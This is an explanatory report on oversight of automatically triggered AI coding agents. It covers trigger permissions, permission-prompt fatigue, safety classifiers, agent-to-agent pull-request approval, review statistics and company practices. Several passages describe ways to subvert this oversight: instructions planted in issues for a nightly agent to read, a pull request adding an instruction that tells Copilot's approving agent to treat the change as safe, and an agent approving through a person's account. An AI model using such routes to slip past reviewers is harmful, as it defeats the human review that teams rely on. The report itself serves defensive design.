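| During the run | One command or a plan, and the work so far | The rest of the run | Harm spread over several commands that each look safe |
| Before merging | The proposed code and any test results | The finished code | Data the agent has already sent or deleted |
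| Before deployment | The merged code and the expected changes to running systems | The release to customers | Faults that appear only with real customers and data |

Waiting for a person is especially disruptive early in a triggered run. If an alert starts an agent at 2 a.m. and the run needs approval, the agent does nothing until an engineer wakes up. Teams can avoid this delay with a rule that automatically decides who may start the agent.

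### Who can cause the event

The person who writes an automation chooses which event starts it, but whoever causes that event decides when the agent runs and often supplies part of its task. If an agent runs whenever someone opens an issue, anyone who can open an issue can start it. They never see the agent's token, but the agent uses it to respond to what they wrote.

This matters inside companies too. A Cursor automation can start when someone posts in a public Slack channel or reacts to a message with a particular emoji, so a salesperson with no access to the code could start an agent that edits it. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) announced a similar trigger for Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. The agent starts when a comment contains text that the automation's author has chosen. Anyone who can read earlier comments can copy that text, so it doesn't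 work as a password.

Few of the ready-made components for running AI on GitHub, called actions, can check who started them. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 actions and found that only 21 offered an explicit check on the caller. The share is low even without the 301 actions that turned out not to use a language model.

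Eight of the 10 most used actions had no such check. The other two, from Anthropic and OpenAI, accounted for about 73% of workflow references to those 10 (5,704 of 7,858). Most workflows built on popular actions therefore have a check available, although their authors can set it to allow everyone. A workflow can also run its own check on the caller, so these counts do not show how many agents a stranger could start.

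By default, some products restrict who can trigger an agent. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, Copilot automations ignore events caused by anyone without write access to the repository, unless the automation's author allows them. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar rule for GitHub Agentic Workflows, which also do not run on pull requests from forks (copies of a repository that usually belong to someone else). A public project that wants an agent to sort bug reports from people without write access has to relax the rule on who can trigger it.

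Anthropic leaves more to the creator of a Claude Code routine, who can filter pull requests by author, by label or by whether they come from a fork. A label can serve as a quick form of approval. If the routine starts only on pull requests labelled "needs-backport", and only maintainers can add labels, a maintainer has agreed to each run.

Checking who started a run does not help with scheduled runs, because no particular person starts them. One of Anthropic's suggested routines runs every weeknight and reads all the issues opened since its last run. A stranger who cannot start this agent can still put instructions in an issue, which the agent will read on its next run. The team would need to filter what the agent reads, for example with the integrity levels that GitHub Next proposed.

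### Pull requests from outside contributors

GitHub's existing approval step for ordinary automated jobs also covers agents that run as GitHub workflows. By default, a first-time contributor's pull request does not start workflows until a maintainer approves them. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises the maintainer to read the proposed changes first, especially changes to the workflow files. GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days for approval.

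This default leaves two gaps. Once a maintainer has accepted someone's first contribution, even a typo fix, that person's later pull requests can start workflows without approval. GitHub also exempts the `pull_request_target` trigger from approval, which uses the workflow file from the project's own branch instead of the contributor's version. An agent that reviews outsiders' code may well use this trigger, because a normal run from a fork does not receive stored secrets such as the key to the agent's AI model.

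In June, GitHub (2026) previewed a broader control that lets administrators list which people, roles and apps may start workflows, and which events may trigger a run. Normally, anyone with write access can start workflows. If administrators left Copilot off the list, it could still propose code but would not be able to start other workflows. A trial mode shows what a rule would block before the rule takes effect.

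Since July 28, GitHub has also held runs it considers suspicious, but only in public repositories. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that someone with write access has to approve these runs while logged in to the website. An attacker or agent with only a token presumably cannot do this. GitHub has not disclosed what it looks for or how many false alarms it expects.

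### Is it a loss that nobody approves actions during the run?

Triggered agents usually run without the approval prompts that an interactive agent shows its user. How much protection this removes depends on how carefully people read such prompts.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

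Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks, without telling them what the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six testers refused a command that the classifier would have allowed.

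About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after answering at least 50 prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click.

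The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose mistake could take a product offline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. The test used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier stops legitimate work. Even so, the gap is large enough that a person clicking through prompts looks like a weak safeguard.

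Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

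Losing the chance to review a plan may matter more. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some probably prefer a different design, but they are evidently reading the plans. A team can keep this step for a triggered agent by splitting the job between two automations. One investigates the problem and posts a plan as an issue, and the other starts work when a maintainer adds a label. The approver reads one page instead of dozens of commands, though the fix has to wait until someone reads the plan.

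A classifier suits triggered agents because it works when nobody is there. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for research agents that work overnight and have pull requests ready by morning. But after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, which does not help an unattended run. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. A token with narrow permissions would limit the damage from missed attacks.

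Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. A triggered agent could send only those changes to a person and carry on with the rest of its work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for approval. The engineer abandoned it when Anthropic released the classifier, but asking a person for approval is still useful for the few actions that a company never wants an agent to take alone.

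### What reviewers check before merging

GitHub lets a team protect a branch so that nobody can merge into it until certain conditions are met, typically that the tests pass and one or more reviewers with write access approve. A team can also name code owners for particular files and require an owner's approval to change them. For example, if the payments team owns the payments folder, any colleague could approve an agent's correction to the documentation, but a change to how the company charges customers would need the payments team's approval.

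These rules do not restrict an agent whose credential can bypass them, as an administrator's may.

The reviewer may also have to approve running the tests. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats its coding agent like an outside contributor. The agent's pull requests do not start workflows until a person allows it, because those workflows may have access to passwords or tokens. An engineer may therefore arrive in the morning to a finished but untested fix. Administrators can turn off the approval step to get results sooner if they accept the risk to those credentials.

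Tidy code can also hide problems. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code was more redundant than people's and left more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. Tests rarely detect these problems, because duplicated code can still work.

### When one person can be both author and approver

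Separation of duties fails if an engineer can ask an agent for a change and then approve it. GitHub tries to prevent this for its own agent, Copilot. According to *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so someone else has to approve. According to GitHub's page on required reviews, which is stricter, a person who assigned an issue to Copilot cannot approve the resulting pull request at all.

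GitHub attributes a triggered agent's pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve them. The documentation does not mention the person who triggers the run, so a colleague who starts the automation with a comment may be able to approve the change they asked for. If the repository does not require approvals, the restriction does not stop the creator from merging the work.

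With other companies' agents, the identity settings determine whether an agent's creator can approve its pull requests, because GitHub does not let the author of a pull request approve it. A Claude Code routine opens pull requests under its creator's name, as does a Cursor automation running as "Me", so the creator cannot approve them. An admin can switch the Cursor automation to a service account, which keeps it running after its creator leaves. GitHub then shows `cursor` as the author, so the creator can approve pull requests from an agent whose instructions they wrote.

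An engineer could also open a pull request and have their own agent approve it. Cursor's automations submit approvals as `cursor`, even when they run as a particular person, so GitHub would show two names although only one person was involved.

GitHub blocks `cursor` from approving its own pull requests. In a forum post, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user complained that this stopped one automation from approving small documentation changes made by another. The user considered giving the approving automation a separate GitHub app and key. GitHub would then treat the two automations as separate identities, even though the same person controlled both.

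Requiring two approvals would bring in another person in each of these cases, unless a second agent gave one of them. A team can also require approval from a code owner who did not set up the agent.

### Approval by another agent

Cursor offers an agent that can approve low-risk changes. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent can run whenever someone opens or updates a pull request. It estimates the risk of the change and can approve it if the risk is within a limit the team has chosen. It can wait about eight minutes for Cursor's bug and security reviewers, and it will not approve the change if they find something that needs a person's attention. But if one of those reviewers skips the latest version of the code, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings.

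GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a similar option in September. When an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts toward the number of approvals a repository requires. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and any new commit cancels its approval.

Cursor and Copilot protect the approving agent's instructions differently. If a pull request changes Cursor's approval rules, the agent uses the target branch's version, or requests human review if it cannot find that version. Copilot reads a repository's custom instructions from the branch under review so that authors can test changes to them. An author could therefore add an instruction to treat the change as safe, and Copilot would read it while deciding whether to approve. A pull request cannot change the list of files that Copilot may approve, so administrators should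 keep the instruction files off that list.

The main argument for these tools is that engineers have limited attention and can spend more of it on difficult changes if they do not have to review every corrected typo. *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer* is a first-hand account from Framer, which makes website-building software. In 30 days, an agent approved 155 pull requests in one of its repositories. After monitoring the agent's approvals for a month, Framer had found none that a person would have firmly rejected.

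This is encouraging, but a change can avoid a firm rejection and still contain a bug that a reviewer would have asked the author to fix. The post doesn't count later faults, and the post's author had pushed for the system. It also describes an agent that sometimes approved a change, withdrew approval and then approved it again. The post's author responded by requiring the agent to write a sentence on whether the change could fail silently, whether anyone would notice and whether it had subtle effects. A weak answer to any of these raises the risk rating by one level.

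When a change at Framer is rated "low" risk, the agent looks for a Slack conversation in which someone other than the author has agreed to the approach, though that person does not have to read the code. Changes rated "very low" appear not to need this agreement. Teams also get a message after each automatically approved merge, so they can still object.

Other work at Framer can be merged without a second person's approval. When on call, the post's author has a coding agent called Devin fix trivial bugs, and the approving agent can have a fix merged within minutes of the bug report. A colleague built a triggered version of this process for Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the outside code a project uses. If an update fails, AI repairs it, reviews the repair and may approve it.

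This arrangement works badly if the agent that writes the code and the agent that approves it make the same mistakes. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full reviews to pull requests from its own coding agent. If both agents misunderstand how a payment system handles refunds, Copilot's review adds little. The approving agent may also underestimate the effects of a short settings change on running systems.

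The approving agent's settings need protection as well. Only admins can edit them on Cursor's Enterprise plan, but every member can on the Team plan, so an engineer could raise the risk limit shortly before submitting a change. Smaller customers may therefore need to agree internally on who may change the settings.

Vendors recommend introducing these tools cautiously. cubic, which sells AI code review, offers a "shadow mode" so that a team can test the agent's decisions before they take effect. Its competitor Greptile recommends automatic approval only for low-risk changes. Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers*, a ready-made set of instructions, tells the agent not to approve anything that requires a code owner's review, so a team can use code ownership to reserve approval of certain files for people.

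Approval by an agent makes most sense for changes that are easy to reverse and well covered by tests. It is a poor choice for changes to files that set permissions, start workflows or control releases, because a mistake there could give the next agent more access.

### Before deployment

A team can require approval after code is merged and before it reaches customers. On GitHub, a protected environment can make a release job wait for a reviewer, as it can for an agent's write jobs. The reviewer can look at the test results and the deployment tool's list of planned changes. But one release may combine 30 pull requests, which makes an agent's small fix easy to overlook.

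The delay matters most when the agent has repaired something already failing for customers. Some companies avoid it by releasing every merged change automatically, so the reviewer who approves the merge is the last to check the code. If that reviewer is an agent, the code may reach customers before any person has read it.

Some faults appear only after a release. Anthropic suggests a routine that starts after each deployment, runs basic checks, searches the error logs and posts a "go" or "no-go" message. A person can then use this evidence, which was not available at approval, to decide whether to reverse the release.

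Approval before deployment protects production only if every change must go through the release job. In the AWS interruption, engineers could reportedly let an agent change a live system without a second person's approval. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, argues in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production. If AWS had followed that rule, an agent using an engineer's permissions could not have run commands there either, and would have had to submit its change for release.

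## How does human review of agents' changes vary with team size?

Approval rules determine who may accept an agent's change, but they do not show how many people actually look at it. In public projects of every size, usually only one person does, often the developer who asked for the change. Larger projects involve a second person more often. There is much less evidence on companies, and it comes mainly from the records of a three-engineer start-up and a firm with several hundred engineers.

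### One person is the norm at every size

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied 25,264 pull requests from 2,361 popular GitHub repositories. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex or Claude Code produced each one between May and July 2025, and the project had since merged or closed it. Raida and Hou grouped the repositories by how many people had ever committed code to them: 343 were small (1 to 5 contributors), 456 medium (6 to 15) and 1,562 large (16 or more).

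In 78.9% of the pull requests, one person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and nobody added code. Two or more people took part in the remaining 11.3%. Medium and large projects involved two or more people more often than small ones did, but having only one person take part was still most common in projects of every size.

Heavy use of agents did not seem to bring in more reviewers. Raida looked separately at small projects with more than 30 agentic pull requests in the three months, and told Help Net Security (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*) that most of these projects' pull requests still had one reviewer. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled, according to figures Raida gave the outlet that are not in the paper.

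### Checking the figures by size

The paper reports that contributors to small projects were much more likely to take part in agentic pull requests than those to larger projects. Project size group accounted for about 62% of the variation in the share of contributors who took part.

Much of this result is arithmetic, because one person is a larger share of a small team than of a large one. If exactly one person in every project worked with an agent, the share taking part would be at least 20% in every small project, between 7% and 17% in every medium one, and no more than about 6% in every large one. The result therefore does not show that small teams are keener on agents.

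The average number of pull requests per project has a different problem. Multiplying each reported average by the number of projects gives more pull requests than the study contains:

| Contributors | Projects | Reported average | Implied pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 343 | 50.2 | 17,219 |
| 6 to 15 | 456 | 5.6 | 2,554 |
| 16 or more | 1,562 | 6.7 | 10,465 |
| All | 2,361 | | 30,238 |

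The total is almost 5,000 higher than 25,264, so at least one average must be wrong or come from a different set of pull requests. If the averages for medium and large projects are right, the average for small projects can only be about 36.

Even with that correction, small projects would account for nearly half of the pull requests but only 15% of the repositories. The typical small project had only one or two agentic pull requests, so the busier half must have produced nearly all of them. The 78.9% therefore largely reflects the habits of some very active small projects. A project with one contributor also has nobody else to ask for a review.

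The percentages also use different totals. The count behind 78.9% is 19,488, which is 77.1% of 25,264. This discrepancy may arise because Raida and Hou left out some rare combinations of reviewers and committers, but their 9.8% is a share of the full sample. When recalculated, the share for two or more people is between 11% and 13%, depending on whether the rare combinations count. This makes little difference to the conclusion.

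A more serious limitation is that the contributor count includes everyone who has ever committed code. A project with 40 past contributors but only one active maintainer would count as a large project with a single reviewer. Some of the single-person review in the large group may therefore come from small teams.

### What counted as a reviewer?

Raida and Hou's data came from AIDev, a public collection of agentic pull requests that several other studies have used. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, the same set that Raida and Hou started from and narrowed down. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9% (5,350 pull requests).

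Even if all 5,350 were in Raida and Hou's sample, they would make up only 21% of it. Yet every category in their classification has at least one human reviewer. Raida and Hou must therefore have counted much lighter involvement as review, probably including merging or closing a pull request, since they collected those events too. Duma and colleagues may have undercounted reviews, because they treated an approval without a comment as no review.

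Some of the people who "reviewed and committed" may also have only started Codex and then merged its work. Russo (2026) notes in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that a pull request from Codex or Claude Code appears under the name of whoever launched the agent. Raida and Hou removed commits that named an agent, but they would have attributed an unlabelled commit to the developer.

Merge times suggest that this was common. Russo found that developers or bots merged 57.7% of the accepted agentic pull requests in this collection within six minutes of creation. Someone can read a small fix in that time, and a developer may have read the code before the agent opened the pull request. But the 78.9% figure is better evidence that only one person was involved than that this person checked the code carefully.

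### How review changed after mid-2025

Raida and Hou's three months fell in a period when projects were merging a lot of agents' work without human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced the history of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than 50% of merged agentic pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the figure had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for people's own pull requests.

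Projects were also selective about what they left unreviewed. In projects that merged some agentic pull requests without review, the unreviewed share was 69% for changes to tests and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change.

Having any human review is not the same as having an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who took part in each project's pull requests and averaged the results, so that a busy project counted no more than a quiet one:

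| Who took part in the review | Agentic pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agentic pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. "The author" generally means the developer who started the agent. By that definition, someone else took part in reviewing 25.4% of agentic pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human pull requests. If the agent counts as the author instead, the developer counts as an independent reviewer and the agentic figure rises to 65.5%.

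The lower figure is more relevant to separation of duties. A developer who wrote the request may have misunderstood the problem, and the agent's code may repeat the misunderstanding. Another person is more likely than that developer to notice it.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) applies this stricter standard to a smaller sample of 230 agentic pull requests merged between May 7 and June 5. All came from repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars. No human other than the author had reviewed 44.3% of them. In a newer edition covering July 16 to August 14, the figure was 54.5% of 268 pull requests.

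This does not mean that the improvement Agarwal and colleagues found has reversed. Their 12% figure covers only pull requests with no human review, while Amplifying's figures also include those that only the author reviewed. The rise between Amplifying's two editions is also uncertain, because each percentage has a margin of error of about six points if the pull requests are independent, and a wider one if many came from the same projects.

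In Amplifying's data, the share of pull requests with a human reviewer ranges from 33.3% for Claude Code to 78.3% for Copilot and 87.5% for Cursor. Part of this variation may come from how the agents use accounts. Copilot opens pull requests under its own name, so the developer who requested the work can count as a separate reviewer. With Claude Code, that developer is usually the author and so cannot count as one. Account use does not explain every difference, because Devin also has its own account and its rate was only 41.7%.

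### Differences that team size does not explain

Projects of similar size can treat agents' work very differently. Russo compared how long agents' pull requests stayed open before someone merged or closed them. About two fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after Russo accounted for the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, age and amount of code.

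Repositories also differed more in how long they took over agents' pull requests than over people's, with 1.76 times as much variation between repositories for agents. This ratio rose to 2.00 after accounting for team size and automated testing, so something else about these projects, such as who launches the agents or what the maintainers expect, seems to matter more. Russo measured team size by counting the people who had recently opened pull requests, which probably reflects the active team better than counting everyone who ever contributed.

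Codebase size is a separate issue from team size, since one developer may maintain thousands of files. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, October 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agentic pull requests in 2,034 repositories. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used.

These comments were more common in larger codebases. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would raise a 5% rate to about 6.6%. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern. Farrag did not measure team size, so the study cannot show whether larger teams review better. But it does suggest that reviewers of large codebases more often need to know about code outside the pull request, so adding a second reviewer who lacks that knowledge may not help much.

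### Review inside two companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

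The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

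A company with hundreds of engineers thus merged many changes that no second person had reviewed. Its staff probably reviewed more pull requests in total than before, because volume had tripled, but they could not keep up. The decline in the share reviewed does not seem to have come from reviewers treating AI's work more leniently. When He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, people were about equally likely to review either kind.

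This company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and pushed hard for more output, so other companies may not have seen the same fall. But more pull requests per engineer would strain reviewers anywhere, and triggered agents can open more of them without any engineer deciding to start the work.

The smaller company is Bashi AI, a three-engineer London start-up that makes credit-analysis software. Its technical lead describes its practice in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). The company merged 786 pull requests between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and Manji links at least 657 of them to agents.

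In the first ten weeks, 264 of 391 merges had no prior approval from anyone but the author (Manji excludes routine bot updates from these counts). While preparing for an audit of how it protects customers' data, the company began to enforce a rule requiring approval from someone other than the author. From October 3, all 263 merges into the main code had that approval. A team of three can therefore record a second approver for every change if it requires one.

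The records overstated how much people had checked. For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had personally made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts. One of those engineers also used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve.

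This is one team's description of its own practice, but it casts doubt on every count in this section that relies on GitHub's records. Researchers who saw only those records would have concluded that a second person approved every change. He et al. filtered out automated accounts, but that would miss an agent using a reviewer's own account.

### Does a second reviewer find more faults?

A second reviewer can catch faults without lowering the merge rate, which is the share of changes a project accepts, because a reviewer who finds a fault usually asks for a correction and then accepts the change. The nearly equal merge rates in Raida and Hou's data therefore don't show that a second reviewer adds nothing.

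Suppose two groups of 100 pull requests each include 30 faulty ones. One reviewer finds 10 of these in the first group, and two reviewers find 20 in the second. If someone corrects every fault found and each group merges 81 pull requests, the merge rates are the same, although the second group's code is better.

The groups that Raida and Hou compared also did different work. Raida told Help Net Security that pull requests with one reviewer most often added features, while those with several people most often fixed faults. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), Nachuma and Zibran found that agentic pull requests that got reviewers' attention were more likely to be accepted, and suggested that reviewers put their effort into changes that already looked promising. A project might also add a second reviewer because a change looks risky. Either habit would distort a comparison between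 one reviewer and several.

There are reasons to expect a second reviewer to help. If each reviewer has probability *p* of finding a fault and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)².

If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of catching a problem in an agent's change, adding a second reviewer raises the chance that at least one catches it from 40% to 64%. Real reviewers are less independent, which would make the gain smaller. They may both trust the agent's description of its change, or each may read less carefully because the other is also looking.

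Reviewers disagree often enough for a second opinion to change some decisions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. The rejections show that acceptance depends partly on who is reviewing. Some may have reflected taste or changed standards, so they don't show that almost a third of the code was faulty.

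Reviews may also become less thorough when a team relies on the same reviewer. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agentic pull requests in the AIDev collection. These reviewers gave approval in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their line comments fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same period, the approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell.

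Yu and colleagues think that reviewers grew used to approving agents' work and checked it less. The agents may also have improved, which would justify fewer comments, but the study did not measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers. A team of two can do little of this, so if reviewers do check less as they get used to approving, the problem probably affects small teams most.

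How a second reviewer checks a change may matter more than whether there is one. Both of Bashi AI's engineers told Manji that their reviews were useful when they tested a change against something outside the pull request, such as real data or extreme values, and that reading the changed lines alone added little. One engineer ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed. The author fixed it before merging. But the same engineer approved two other pull requests on condition that someone also fixed a misleading figure, and both were merged without that fix. GitHub had recorded the conditional approvals as ordinary ones.

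Farrag cites older studies of human-written code that associate low review coverage, and reviewers who don't know the code, with more defects after release. None of these studies tested agents' code.

At the larger company, by contrast, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, even as people reviewed a smaller proportion of the work. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, AI reviewers were checking many more changes by then and may have caught faults that people would have found. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss incidents and code that has become harder to maintain.

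Researchers would need to follow the code after merging to compare one reviewer with two. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), for example, measures how often projects reversed a pull request within 90 days, and reports 10.5% for Claude Code and 11.5% for people, a difference small enough to be chance. Researchers could compare reversal rates for one and two reviewers in the same way, ideally after assigning reviewers at random so that risky changes did not all go to pairs.

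Counting only reversals would miss less obvious problems. In *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy used a code-checking tool to look for problems introduced by 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written. They concluded that a merge was not a reliable sign of good code.

No one yet knows how many more faults a second reviewer finds in an agent's code. Requiring a second reviewer is still reasonable where a fault would have serious consequences, provided that person knows the code and tests something the first reviewer did not.

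### What 2025 open-source data cannot show about companies now

A public repository's contributor count is a poor guide to how a company of similar size works. Three people who maintain a public tool can merge whatever they like, while three engineers in a company of 2,000 may have to follow company-wide approval rules and can ask a security team for help. Raida and Hou's method would put both groups in the smallest category.

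Open-source projects also get changes from strangers, while most changes in a company come from colleagues who can explain them in a meeting or a chat. A public record may not include a conversation in which a second person agreed to a change. It also leaves out what happens between merging and release, when a company may require another approval.

Raida and Hou's data also predates some product changes. It ends in July 2025, before the general-purpose triggered agents of early 2026 and before Copilot's approvals could count toward the required number of approvals. Review practices were already changing quickly in the following seven months, as the fall in unreviewed pull requests shows.

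Most of the 2025 pull requests probably also came from agents that a person had started. Russo could identify the developer who launched the agent for 80% of a sample of nearly 12,000 agentic pull requests. Almost all of the rest came from Devin, whose records often do not name the developer. The developers who launched agents knew what the agents were supposed to do and were often waiting for the results. If an alert starts an agent at 2 a.m., there may be no such person. The work may go to an on-call engineer who has never seen the automation's instructions, or stay unread until someone clears the backlog. The 2025 figures do not measure how often either happens.

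## How do small, medium and large organisations arrange access, staging and ownership?

Large companies tend to split responsibility for an agent between teams. One team supplies the machines and credentials, other teams set up automations, and an engineer other than the requester reviews each change. In a small company, the same two or three people often do all of this. Most of the detailed accounts come from larger companies describing systems they built, or from firms that sell to them. These accounts explain how each system should work but rarely give failure rates.

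The best-documented medium-sized example is Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending. It had more than 300 engineers in November 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). The table compares Ramp with the payments company Stripe and the .NET runtime, an open-source project led by Microsoft. Ramp's column relies partly on Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* and Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory*. Linear and Port both sell software to engineering teams, and Ramp is a Linear customer. Stripe's column comes mainly from *Minions*, on Stripe's own engineering blog.

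| | Ramp | Stripe | .NET runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,600 people | Number of engineers undisclosed | 4,493 pull requests from people in ten months |
| What starts a run | More often an automation than a person | An engineer | A schedule |
| Agent's access | Most of an engineer's tools, and a cleaned, read-only copy of production data | A small set of internal tools, and no real user data | Read-only |
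| Where changes wait | A separate virtual machine, then a pull request | A test machine, then a branch | A buffer of requests, then a draft pull request |
| Who reviews | An AI reviewer, then a person | The engineer who started the run, then a colleague | The project's maintainers |
| Who owns the agent | A core team of about five | An internal tools team | The maintainers responsible for infrastructure |

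### Isolated machines instead of permission prompts

Stripe's agents, which it calls minions, never ask for permission during a run. Each one works on a "devbox", the same kind of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers use for their own coding. It holds the source code and runs the services under development, but cannot reach real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Stripe lets the agent do anything on the devbox because a mistake there would affect only that machine, which engineers can easily replace.

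Stripe's agent decides how to make a change, but a fixed program runs the style checks and pushes the branch. If the tests fail after the first push, the agent gets one more attempt, and then the branch goes back to the engineer who started the run. If the engineer is satisfied with the code, they open the pull request and ask a colleague to review it. Stripe was merging more than 1,300 of these pull requests a week in February 2026.

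The first of those two readers is available only because a person starts every run. When one of Stripe's tests gives inconsistent results, a program opens a ticket with a button that starts a minion, but a person has to press it. Spotify's staff request changes in Slack or GitHub. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), one agent first gathers the details from them, then passes instructions to a second agent that writes the code. A triggered agent has nobody to answer its questions or to read the code before the pull request opens. It could use Stripe's isolated machines unchanged, but it would need a different arrangement for review.

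Minions also use tools that connect to internal systems and outside services, so their machines are not completely isolated. Stripe keeps nearly 500 of these tools in one place. Each minion gets a small selection by default, engineers can add more for their own minions, and a separate control blocks destructive actions. A new tool immediately becomes available to hundreds of agents across the company, although each is set up to use only some of the collection. Sharing tools saves work, but one that reveals too much could expose data through many agents at once.

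Stripe built its devboxes for engineers long before it had agents. A start-up can rent an isolated container from a vendor such as Anthropic or Cursor, but it has to supply its own test data and working copies of its services. A start-up without these may be tempted to connect the agent to production.

Ramp's agent, Inspect, has wider access than a minion. Port reports that Ramp deliberately gave it the same tools as a human engineer, including tools for error reports, logs and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a product on or off). Rahul Sengottuvelu, Ramp's chief technology officer, was more cautious in Anthropic's interview series *Office Hours*, saying that Ramp tried to give the model "what it needs, but nothing more". He also confirmed that it used read-only keys for services such as Datadog. Both descriptions could be true if Inspect can read a lot but change little outside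 its own virtual machine. That would protect Ramp well against deletions but less well against leaks like GitLost.

Another Ramp agent, the On-call Assistant, closely resembles the alert example at the start. It runs whenever an incident is assigned to an engineer, posts an explanation of the cause in the incident's Slack channel and can open a pull request with a fix. Nobody starts it manually, but the assigned engineer is already responsible for the incident and has a reason to read the result. With a nightly clean-up job, nobody is in that position unless the team appoints someone to read the results.

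### Owning the platform and owning the automation

At Ramp, four engineers, a director and a part-time product manager own Inspect, although more than 150 other engineers have contributed to its code. Ramp's security team helped set up the network rules and the keys. According to Linear, a central team decides what agents can access, and other teams build their own automations within those limits. Sengottuvelu called the arrangement "very decentralized" and said that Ramp also lets people build competing systems.

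Managing credentials centrally spares each team from designing its own and lets the security team correct a bad key in one place. But the core team cannot know what every automation is for. Port reports that Inspect passed one million sessions in July 2026, or roughly 4,000 a day since its second version launched in November 2025. If an automation's author changes jobs, Inspect's owners can keep the platform running without knowing whether anyone still wants that automation's results.

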